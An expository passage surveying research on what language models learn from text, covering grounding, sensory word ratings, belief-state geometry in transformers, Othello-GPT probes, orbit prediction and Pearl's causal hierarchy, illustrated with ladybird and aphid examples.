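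ladybird and lacewing: (4×3 + 3×4 + 0×0) / (5×5) = 0.96

ladybird and rose: (4×0 + 3×3 + 0×4) / (5×5) = 0.36

The counts place the ladybird close to the lacewing and much further from the rose, because both insects prey on aphids and people who know this write about it. Predictive training pushes a language model to treat two words alike when similar text surrounds them, although the model doesn't fill in a table like this one.

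The table also suggests that text might fall short on things people rarely write down because their readers already know them, such as what it feels like when a ladybird walks across your hand. If nobody mentions something, and nothing people do mention depends on it, no amount of counting will recover it.

Two older studies found that text carries some of the structure of the perceptible world. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared models' embeddings of colour words with a colour space in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) trained probes, which are simple functions that estimate a quantity from a network's internal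 states, on the Llama 2 models. The probes recovered the approximate latitude and longitude of places and the dates of historical figures and events. A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Text could supply the information about places because neighbouring towns share rivers, roads and local news, so writing about them can collectively reflect their locations even if no single text describes the whole map.

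### What a perfect learner could recover

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues asked what even a perfect learner could recover from unlimited text. They started from a version of Bender and Koller's argument about computer code, in which a system reads programs but never sees them run. One reply points to assertions, the lines in which programmers check their work by stating, for example, that x equals 3. Programmers mostly write assertions they expect to be true, so the assertions reveal something about what the code means. Ordinary sentences can do the same, as when someone writes that this cat is the cat Mary owns.

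Merrill and colleagues gave their learner an idealised source of assertions, which it can query to find out whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The answers are always correct. After finitely many queries about an expression, the learner must store a representation of it. A second procedure, without access to the source, must then determine from the stored representations whether two expressions have the same value in any context where both are valid. If this procedure is always right, the learner has emulated the meaning of the language, at least as far as sameness of value is concerned.

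Emulation is possible for every language that is strongly transparent, which means that an expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. Simple arithmetic is an example, because "2 + 6" is 8 wherever it occurs. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals the target expression, and stores the position of the first match. "2 + 2" and "4" get the same position and "2 + 6" gets a different one, so comparing positions always shows whether two expressions have the same value.

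Emulation can become impossible when the value of an expression can change with its context. Consider a family of languages that are identical except for a secret number m, which may be infinite. In each language, the learner must work out when "n is less than m" has the same value as "true", where the context supplies n. Suppose it checks 10, 500 and 1,000,000, and the values match each time. These results fit an infinite m, but they also fit m = 1,000,001, and the two languages differ when n is 1,000,002. However many values the learner checks before it stops, some finite m is larger than all of them, so no single learner can emulate every language in the family.

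This result supports the octopus argument less than it might seem to. The learner fails because it must make no errors across infinitely many contexts, and a person given the same finite evidence couldn't rule out a very large finite m either. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues don't claim to prove anything about natural languages, but they expect them to be harder than code because the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on surroundings that aren't described in the text.

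Context seems to make learning harder in practice. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), researchers trained language models on expressions from a strongly transparent logical language, without giving them the expressions' values. The models could consistently evaluate and compare the expressions, but performance dropped substantially when the researchers removed the transparency and kept everything else the same.

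### Ratings of taste, touch and movement

Natural language is full of context-dependent words, so we need experiments to find out how much a model learns from it about things it can't sense. Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate how pleasant or exciting a word is, how strongly people experience the thing it names through each sense, and how much that thing involves moving each part of the body. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models the same questions about roughly 4,400 words. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro had also trained on images. The GPT models kept replying that they had no body when asked about bodily experience, so the researchers asked what "human beings" experience instead.

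For each kind of rating, Xu and colleagues tested whether each model agreed with individual people significantly less than people agreed with one another. They found no significant shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensorimotor ratings, such as pleasantness or size, but in only 4 of 24 on sensory ratings and 2 of 20 on movement ratings. GPT-4 accounted for all six of these sensory and movement results.

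An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported a large gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5's ratings for sight had a correlation of only 0.27 with the average human ratings, against 0.76 for GPT-4. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the model ranked the words exactly as people do.) The correlations for foot and leg movements were 0.38 and 0.58. On pleasantness, both models scored about 0.9.

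Better training on text may account for much of what looked like an effect of training on images. GPT-4 tended to improve most on the ratings that, among people, correlate with ratings for sight. The strength of that correlation accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2. This pattern could reflect training on images, but the models in each pair also differed in other ways that their developers haven't fully disclosed. GPT-4 also did as well as individual people on taste, which images can't easily explain because people's ratings for taste have almost no correlation with their ratings for sight. Xu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed comparably to GPT-4.

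*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) reports a similar test of 21 more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions ranging from colour and taste to morality. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76 on average, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.89 for agreement among people, and larger models did better. The two small Gemma 3 models whose internal workings the researchers examined were still weak on the sensory dimensions. Yet both had internal features that tracked even the sensory ratings, so these models may carry more information than their answers show. However, the researchers picked the best match from many candidate features, which makes high correlations easier to find.

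The models did much worse when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". People often mention feelings and inner states, whereas the models mostly gave verbal associations. For each word, the researchers compared how often the models' and people's answers fell into each category. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, against a ceiling above 0.9, and larger models did no better.

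Chlapanis and colleagues conclude from this that models have the relevant information but do not use it as people do. That seems right, but it is less clear that the difference comes from a lack of sensory experience. Developers train these models to write like helpful assistants, and an assistant asked about justice may well give an answer closer to a definition than to a memory.

### What people born blind know about animals

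People born blind are a useful comparison because they must learn what animals look like without seeing them. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked blind and sighted people to order animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups agreed substantially on everything except colour, though there were smaller differences. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears larger than cows.

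Kim and her colleagues found a pattern of disagreements between blind and sighted participants which suggested that the blind participants were working out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. If they were instead remembering what sighted people had told them, they should have known most about whatever sighted people find easiest to put into words. That turned out to be colour, which the two groups agreed on least. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and a beak, but has to be told that its breast is red.

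A language model could make the same inferences, since text contains a lot of information about kinds and habitats. It could also remember far more descriptions than a person could. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a person takes in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, and a large language model trains on at least a thousand times as many. We might therefore expect models to do better than blind people on the colours of animals, and perhaps worse where the inference relies on having a body.

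Blind people can touch a cat or hear a crow, so their understanding of things they can't see doesn't show that text alone would be enough. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind participants who described objects and animals listed roughly 1.5 times fewer visual features than sighted participants, but more features related to shape and animal sounds. Few people would conclude that the blind participants don't know what a crow is. Those who take a model's unusual lists of properties as evidence that it lacks a concept need to explain why the same inference fails for blind people.

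Appearance may also matter less to knowledge of animals than sighted city-dwellers assume. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people differ more in how they compare birds or mammals than in how they compare places. It also cites evidence that experts and people living in closer contact with nature rely more on an animal's behaviour and ecology than on its looks. People write at length about animals' behaviour and ecology.

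### How a network links a scene to a word

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how a network comes to use information about a scene when it produces a word, which none of the studies above shows. They trained small models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with young children, with notes describing what was going on. They gave every word two unrelated codes, one for the notes and one for speech, so the codes themselves did not link "book" in a scene to "book" in a sentence.

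They then tested 100 common nouns. The model received a note that a child had asked for a new book, followed by the words "I love this", and the researchers measured its surprisal at "book", which is the same negative logarithm that serves as the penalty in predictive training. They repeated the test with other objects in the note. The benefit of the matching scene is

gain = average surprisal with the wrong object − surprisal with the right object

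The gain grew during training in two modern kinds of network, transformers and Mamba-2, but barely appeared in LSTMs, an older design. Early in training, how often the two codes occurred near each other explained the gain in the modern networks fairly well. Later it explained the gain less well, while the gain kept rising, so these networks had learned something beyond which codes tend to go together.

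In a 12-layer transformer, the researchers traced much of the effect to a few attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current position. These heads, mostly in the middle layers, passed information from the object in the scene to the point where the model was about to produce the object's name. When the researchers switched them off, average surprisal rose from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it almost unchanged, at 4.76. If surprisal was calculated with natural logarithms, the rise is equivalent to cutting the probability of the right word by more than half.

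Wu and colleagues call this symbol grounding, but the "scene" in their main experiment is a description that somebody typed. They accept that the result can also be interpreted as showing how symbols become connected to one another. A second experiment replaced the typed descriptions with the output of a vision network trained without any text, and the result was similar but somewhat weaker. This is better evidence of a link to something outside language, but Coelho Mollo and Millière's objection to Harnad's horse detector applies here too.

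### Whether different senses lead to one structure

If a network trained only on text and another trained only on photographs arrange things in the same way, the arrangement might come from the world rather than from either kind of data. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Xie and Alanwar cite this work for the finding that as vision and language models get larger, they measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways.

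Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, defend the convergence but reject the Platonic interpretation. They argue that an embedding carries information only through its relations to other embeddings. If a developer trains the same network twice from different random starting points, the numbers for "cat" differ, but the distances between "cat" and everything else stay much the same. Researchers can therefore compare a text model with an image model by listing the distances between every pair of items in each model and checking whether the two lists agree.

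The evidence that Ramidi and Scharp collect is uneven. Schnaus and colleagues tried to match the categories in a vision model with those in a language model using only these distances, without being told which image went with which word. In a test with ten categories, few enough to check every possible matching, they matched up to 100% correctly. A more scalable method classified 51.1% of the images in a standard set correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. But comparisons between language models and recordings of brain activity during stories gave correlations of only 0.06 to 0.09. Correlations that small may show that some structure is shared, but hardly that the structures are the same.

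Models can also agree without having found the structure of reality. People write the text, take the photographs and choose the subjects of both. Ramidi and Scharp raise the possibility that the shared structure reflects human brains, conditions on Earth or the embedding methods themselves. A common human source would be enough to explain much of the agreement. But people's choices depend partly on what the world is like, so the agreement can still be evidence about it.

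### Newman's objection

Even perfect agreement in structure would leave a problem that the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928. Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things, and not what the things or the relations are. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman objected that we would then know almost nothing, because any large enough collection of things can be given any structure we like.

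Suppose a model has three internal states, A, B and C, with a relation that runs from A to B and from B to C. This matches a food chain in which a spider eats a ladybird and the ladybird eats an aphid. We can invent another relation with the same structure by stipulating that a teacup "glorps" a stamp, the stamp glorps the Moon, and nothing else glorps anything. We could also keep the three animals and stipulate instead that the aphid glorps the spider and the spider glorps the ladybird. So if all we know is that A, B and C match some three things under some relation, we have learned only that there are at least three things.

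The best reply is to restrict which relations count. The three states can be assigned to the three animals in six ways, but only one fits if the relation has to be eating. Schnaus and colleagues could match images with words only because they had likewise decided in advance which items and which distances to compare. Some ambiguity can remain, since a ladybird and a lacewing that both eat aphids could swap places. Adding more relations, such as which of them has spots, will usually remove it.

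The defender then has to explain why eating is the right relation and glorping isn't. A fuller description of eating's structure won't help, because Newman could invent another relation that fits it. A causal answer does better. If ladybirds ate leaves instead of aphids, people would have written different sentences, and training would have produced different relations among the model's states. Nothing about the teacup or the Moon affected the sentences or the model in this way.

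This reply implies that structure alone can't determine what a model's states are about, since something outside the structure has to connect those states to things in the world. But a few such connections may help establish many others. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which Aho and colleagues gave a simulated learner some words already paired with images, then showed it two new words and two new images. The learner had to choose between the two possible pairings by comparing how the new items related to the ones it knew. With about 21 known pairs, it was right roughly 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 83 pairs, it was right about 90% of the time.

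## What learning to predict a sequence makes a model represent

Text can carry a lot of information about the world, but how much of it, if any, a model learns depends on what its training rewards. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, claimed that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) call this a natural intuition, but not a formal one, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. Part of the claim follows mathematically from how training penalises poor predictions, but the rest needs to be tested by experiment.

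### What the lowest possible penalty requires

Suppose that after a history h, meaning everything in the sequence so far, the next token is x with probability p(x|h), and that the model gives x the probability q(x|h). Averaged over all the tokens that could come next, the penalty is

average penalty = −Σ p(x|h) log q(x|h)

Adding and subtracting Σ p(x|h) log p(x|h) splits this into two parts:

average penalty = −Σ p(x|h) log p(x|h) + Σ p(x|h) log [p(x|h) / q(x|h)]

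The first part is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the next token is even for someone who knows the true probabilities. The second is the divergence between the data and the model, which is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

For example, suppose that "ladybirds eat" continues with "aphids" 80% of the time and with "mites" 20% of the time. The entropy is 0.50, which training cannot remove. A model that gives each word a probability of one half has an average penalty of 0.69, so the divergence, which training can remove, is 0.19.

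A model with the lowest possible penalty must therefore predict differently after any two histories that tend to have different next tokens. If the next token has the same probabilities after both histories, the model can make the same prediction.

This constrains only the model's outputs. A huge table of histories and probabilities would satisfy it as well as an internal model of insects would. It also describes a perfect predictor, which no real model is. If a distinction matters after one history in a thousand, and ignoring it adds 0.19 to the penalty each time, the average penalty rises by only about 0.0002. Training may never remove an error that small.

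### Causal states

Two sequences can give the same odds for the next token but different odds for later ones. Shai and colleagues illustrate this with a source that keeps producing a 0, a 1, and then a 0 or 1 chosen at random. Someone who starts watching partway through and sees "01" can work out that the random symbol comes next. Someone who sees "10" can't tell which symbol was random. In both cases, 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next. But if the next symbol is 0, the one after it is certain: 0 following "010", and 1 following "100". A predictor that had stored "01" and "10" as the same thing, and kept no other record, would have to guess.

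A predictor that relies on a running summary of the past must therefore keep apart any two histories that differ in their whole futures, not just in their next tokens. Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, groups histories in this way. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state when

P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

for every possible future. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved in *Computational Mechanics* (2001) that the causal states, together with the rules for moving between them, form the minimal representation consistent with accurate prediction. A predictor can draw more distinctions than these, but it can't draw fewer without losing accuracy somewhere.

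*The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) even calls this representation a process's "effective theory", comparable to its equations of motion. But although the states are called "causal", they don't contain knowledge of interventions. In a record of barometer readings and weather, a falling reading and a steady one belong to different causal states because storms follow the first more often. The record doesn't show whether pushing the needle down would bring a storm.

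The theory also may not apply to language models. A recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size summary from one step to the next, has to keep these distinctions in the summary to predict as well as possible. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens in its context, so it could work out what it needs at each step instead of storing it. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, stress that training on the next token alone does not guarantee that a transformer will form such a summary. Researchers have to test whether it does so anyway.

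### Belief states inside transformers

Shai and colleagues tested this with artificial sources whose workings they knew exactly. Each source was a hidden Markov model, a system that moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. An ideal observer can't see the state, but can keep a list of how likely each state is, called a belief state. When symbol x appears, the observer updates the belief b by the rule

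new b = bTₓ / (sum of the entries of bTₓ)

where Tₓ is a table giving the chance of each move between states that also emits x.

For one source with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, with each corner representing certainty about one state. The researchers trained a transformer on sequences from this source. They then fitted a linear map from its 64-number internal states to points in the triangle, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which internal state, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from the fitting method.

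A second source emitted two random bits and then a third that depended on whether the first two differed. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about this source's state, and many of them imply the same next-symbol prediction. The distances between the transformer's internal states closely matched the distances between these beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). So this transformer retained information it didn't need to predict the next symbol, although the researchers could read that information only by combining all the layers.

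These sources had between three and five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformers used the beliefs. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) went further in both respects in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six existing language models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of the hidden Markov models themselves, so the language models are unlikely to have been trained on their sequences. The language models' predictions improved rapidly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, with no change to their parameters. Linear maps then recovered the beliefs with R² values that peaked between 0.83 and 0.99.

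The researchers also edited the models' internal states over the last ten letters to encode a different belief, and the predictions shifted towards what that belief implied. When they inserted a random belief instead, the predictions did not shift that way.

This is decent evidence that language models can infer the hidden state of an unfamiliar source from its outputs. It is less clear how much of the belief they use. The next-letter prediction is part of the belief, so the edits may have worked only by changing that part. The linear maps also scored surprisingly well on many sequences with only short-range patterns, which suggests some of the R² came from something simpler than a full belief.

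Real text comes from a far more complicated source. Shai and colleagues point out that a full belief state for language, or even for a board game, would have more dimensions than the network has room for. The network would have to compress it, and we can't work out from the theory of perfect prediction which information an imperfect predictor discards.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known attempt to find out used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each new disc flips any lines of the opponent's discs that it traps, so a single move can change the colour of many discs. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the model has 25 million parameters and makes legal moves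 more than 99% of the time.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the next step with a story in which you are playing Othello and hear a bird calling out moves that are nearly always legal. You then find two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board. You would naturally conclude that the bird is keeping track of the game.

To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes, like the ones that recovered the locations of places from Llama 2, to predict the state of each square from the network's internal state. On new games, the more flexible probes got between 88% and 98% of squares right, while linear probes got 76% to 79%. A later team led by Neel Nanda found that linear probes did much better when trained to predict which discs belonged to the player about to move, rather than which were black.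 This makes sense because the network has to predict both players' moves, and the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player moving.

A probe's high accuracy can be misleading because some of the board is easy to guess. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with a simple baseline, the board worked out from the list of moves as if no disc ever flipped. The linear black-or-white probe scored about 75%, which is below this baseline, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network computes flips. The mine-or-theirs probe reached 98.6%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, so it still supports the case for an internal board.

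A flexible probe might also do some of the computing itself, which is one reason to prefer linear probes. As with Llama 2, no probe can show that the network uses what the probe finds, but editing the network's internal state can. If changing that state along the direction a probe found for "this disc is mine" also changes which moves the network predicts, the network must be using something along that direction. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports that such edits did change Othello-GPT's behaviour.

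Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. If a representation is information that a system carries and uses, Othello-GPT does seem to represent the board. But these tests all concern Othello moves, which the networks were trained to predict, so they don't show whether a network would also rely on the board when learning something else about the game.

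### Taxi rides through an incoherent city

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and others trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The transformers almost always proposed legal turns, but when the researchers reconstructed a street map from these routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

Teoh and colleagues reran the test with longer training. A standard transformer made legal turns 100% of the time, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of start and destination were valid. But when two routes reached the same intersection with the same destination, it continued them identically in only 65% of cases. A system working from a coherent map would have done so every time, because the remaining trip is the same. When the researchers forced the transformer onto random legal detours at 75% of its steps, it completed 85% of the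 trips.

They also trained a transformer with the added task of predicting its own next internal state from its current one and the next token. This pushes the network to keep a running summary, which a transformer can otherwise do without. The share of identical continuations rose to 71%, and the model completed 95% of the trips with detours. The improvement was modest, and the reconstructed map still contained errors.

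### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied how a network learns something new from a little data, rather than looking inside the network. When the data allow several generalisations, the one the network tends to produce reveals its inductive bias. A network that has learned to represent Othello in terms of board positions should also generalise in terms of them.

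Their inductive bias probe starts from a candidate world model, which assigns a state φ(x) to every history x. For Othello, x is a list of moves and φ(x) is the resulting board. The researchers randomly assigned each board a 0 or a 1, then fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) on 100 lists of moves, each labelled with its board's number. They recorded the labels m(x) it gave to other lists, and repeated the procedure with 100 sets of random labels.

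There is no correct label for a board that the network hasn't seen. But if it generalises by board, two lists that lead to the same board should get the same label, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different ones. This gives two measures:

respecting state = P[m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)]

distinguishing state = 1 − P[m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

Both scores are needed, because a network that labelled everything 1 would score perfectly on respecting state without distinguishing any states. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For Othello they used reorderings of the same ten opening moves, so that a network couldn't score well just by identifying which moves had been played.

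Five kinds of network were trained on Othello, and each one's top prediction was a legal move more than 99% of the time. The transformer scored 0.70 for treating move sequences that lead to the same board alike, and 0.62 for treating sequences that lead to different boards differently. An identical transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. By these measures, learning to predict moves had not made the transformer more likely to generalise by board.

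Another of their results is more favourable to the trained network. They fine-tuned both transformers to judge which colour had more discs on the board. The one that had learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, and the other 75.4%. So predictive training had taught it something about the board that was useful for a new task, even if it didn't rely on the board by default when generalising from 100 examples.

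Vafa and colleagues then asked what the networks were tracking instead. When they fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. They therefore split the second measure by whether the two different boards in a pair had the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.63 when the legal moves differed and 0.46 when they were the same. All five kinds of network scored lower when the legal moves were the same, so they were partly grouping boards by which moves were legal next.

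Training on next-token prediction most directly encourages a model to group boards that have the same legal moves. Two such boards may well allow different moves later, so a network that kept only a running summary of the game would have to represent them differently. A transformer can instead recompute what it needs from the list of moves.

None of this contradicts the probes and edits on Othello-GPT. A network can contain a representation of the board that probes can read, and use it to choose moves, without relying on it when learning a new task from a few examples. Such a network is good enough for someone who only wants legal moves, but scientists who hope to reuse a model trained on one kind of data to answer other questions also need it to rely on what it represents when it learns new tasks.

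### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues' main example comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The same law also covers things that aren't orbits. The researchers wanted to know whether a network that had learned to predict orbits would get from Kepler to Newton.

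They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions at regular intervals. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. A transformer with 109 million parameters then learned to predict the next position. It did so extremely well, with an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen.

Newton's mechanics describes the state of such a system by its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers applied a version of the inductive bias probe for continuous quantities, using 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state. For comparison, they gave the same data to an "oracle" with direct access to the true state. The transformer generalised quite differently from the oracle. It often made similar predictions for very different states, and its predictions often differed even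 when two states were very similar.

They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true values. Its predictions were poor. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems, then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Five different samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the search method didn't cause the failure.

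When a planet is much lighter than its sun, its mass makes almost no difference to its path. A model could therefore predict the orbit perfectly without representing the planet's mass, which is needed to calculate the force. The test by Vafa and colleagues is therefore open to the objection that it requires information the orbits don't contain, but its design answers most of it. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces within each orbit, which removes the effect of mass. In the larger test, they gave the transformer two true force values from every system it had to generalise to. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the resulting formula was still wrong.

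A smaller test used three leading language models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training text. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most results were poor. However, the numbers were not labelled as forces in the prompt, so the models had to recognise the law from the data, which is harder than applying it on request. Newer models may do better.

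### The reply in *From Kepler to Newton*

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the bins. Each of the 7,000 bins starts training with its own random embedding, so the network has no initial information about which bins are neighbours. Using the embeddings from the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released, the researchers could recover the true coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as a few fuzzy clouds, and a network that represents distances this badly is unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

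They therefore trained transformers on the coordinates themselves. Without bins, small errors built up as a network generated an orbit, until the planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. To prevent this, they added random noise to the earlier positions during training, so the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, these networks predicted orbits better than the ones that used bins.

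But they still hadn't found Newton's force. The researchers next varied how many earlier positions the network could attend to, and probed it for both the force on the planet and the measurements that define its elliptical orbit.

| Earlier positions available | R² for force | R² for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Given many past positions, the network represented the orbit much as Kepler did, by fitting a curve to the whole path. When it was given only two, it could not fit that curve and represented the force instead.

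The experiment was simpler than the one it was designed to answer, with one planet at a time, a single time interval, and a sun whose mass never changed. Because the sun's mass was fixed, the force per unit of the planet's mass depended only on the planet's position, so the network could calculate it without inferring anything hidden. The evidence also comes from linear probes, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge work only if researchers already know what to look for.

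Still, the result is hard to read as evidence that prediction is enough. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs only two. They describe this choice as a general assumption that the future depends on the recent past, not as physics, which is fair because they didn't give the network the law. But the networks with longer memory predicted more accurately, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen one that didn't represent the forces.

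Causal states help to explain why. If the sun's mass is fixed, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, its place on that ellipse and its direction of travel, and vice versa. Kepler's description and Newton's therefore distinguish exactly the same histories. A perfect predictor must distinguish them too, but the penalty does not favour either description. The difference appears only when something new happens, such as a second star passing close by. In Newton's description, that star's force can be added to the sun's, whereas Kepler's ellipse no longer applies.

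In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) take the orbit experiment as the starkest example of a gap between prediction and explanation. They conclude that researchers can't simply extract explanations from a network after training, and have to encourage it to form them while it learns. They seem right about encouraging explanations during training, but their claim about extraction needs qualifying. Liu and colleagues' long-memory network did contain a compact, readable description of orbits, though not the one that explains the most.

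How much to build into a network remains an open question. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 network that recovered the law of gravitation after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. Limiting a network's memory assumes much less, and training it to predict its own next state, as Teoh and colleagues did, assumes even less. But even a mild assumption can be wrong for a given subject. When a parasitic wasp lays an egg in an aphid, the aphid may not die for a week or more. A network that could use only the last two daily aphid counts could not predict the resulting decline.

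## Why predicting an event differs from knowing its causes

A network that predicts orbits almost perfectly may still be useless for working out how a passing star would change them. Everyday records can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a grower knows from years of accurate notes that gardens with ladybirds have more aphid outbreaks than gardens without. She may be able to use this to predict outbreaks well. But if she removes the ladybirds because she thinks they cause outbreaks, she may end up with far more aphids.

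### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels. Let x stand for the presence of ladybirds in a garden and y for an aphid outbreak.

Observation, P(y | x): how likely is an outbreak in a garden where ladybirds happen to live?

Intervention, P(y | do(x)): how likely is an outbreak if somebody puts ladybirds there?

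The counterfactual probability P(yₓ | x′, y′) is the probability that this garden would have had an outbreak if ladybirds had been present, given what actually happened there (x′ and y′).

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines all three with a structural causal model. This is a list of equations that each compute one variable from its direct causes and from background factors the model leaves unexplained. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a fixed value and leave the others alone. To answer a counterfactual question, we use what happened to work out what the background factors could have been, then rerun the altered equations with those factors.

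### Ladybirds in lush and poor gardens

Suppose that half of all gardens are lush and half are poor. Ladybirds live in 80% of the lush gardens but only 20% of the poor ones. Lush growth also feeds aphids, so the chance of an outbreak depends on both things:

| | Ladybirds | No ladybirds |
|---|---|---|
| Lush garden | 60% | 90% |
| Poor garden | 10% | 30% |

In both kinds of garden, outbreaks are less common where there are ladybirds. But out of 100 gardens, 40 lush ones and 10 poor ones have ladybirds, so 80% of the gardens with ladybirds are lush. Of the 50 gardens without ladybirds, only 20% are lush. The observed outbreak rates are therefore

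with ladybirds: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50

without ladybirds: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

Someone who knows only whether a garden has ladybirds should predict more outbreaks where it does, and will be right. Now suppose that somebody places ladybirds in every garden, or removes them from every garden. This doesn't make any garden lush or poor, so each kind still makes up half of the total:

ladybirds everywhere: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

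ladybirds nowhere: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

Ladybirds go along with an outbreak rate 8 percentage points higher, yet putting them everywhere instead of nowhere lowers the rate by 25 points. The two calculations use the same four numbers from the table and differ only in how they weight them. With g for the kind of garden, they are

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, g) P(g | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, g) P(g)

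Bareinboim and colleagues give an invented medical example with the same kind of reversal. Doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps these patients but harms everyone else. Survival is 74% among patients who take the drug and 32% among those who don't. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

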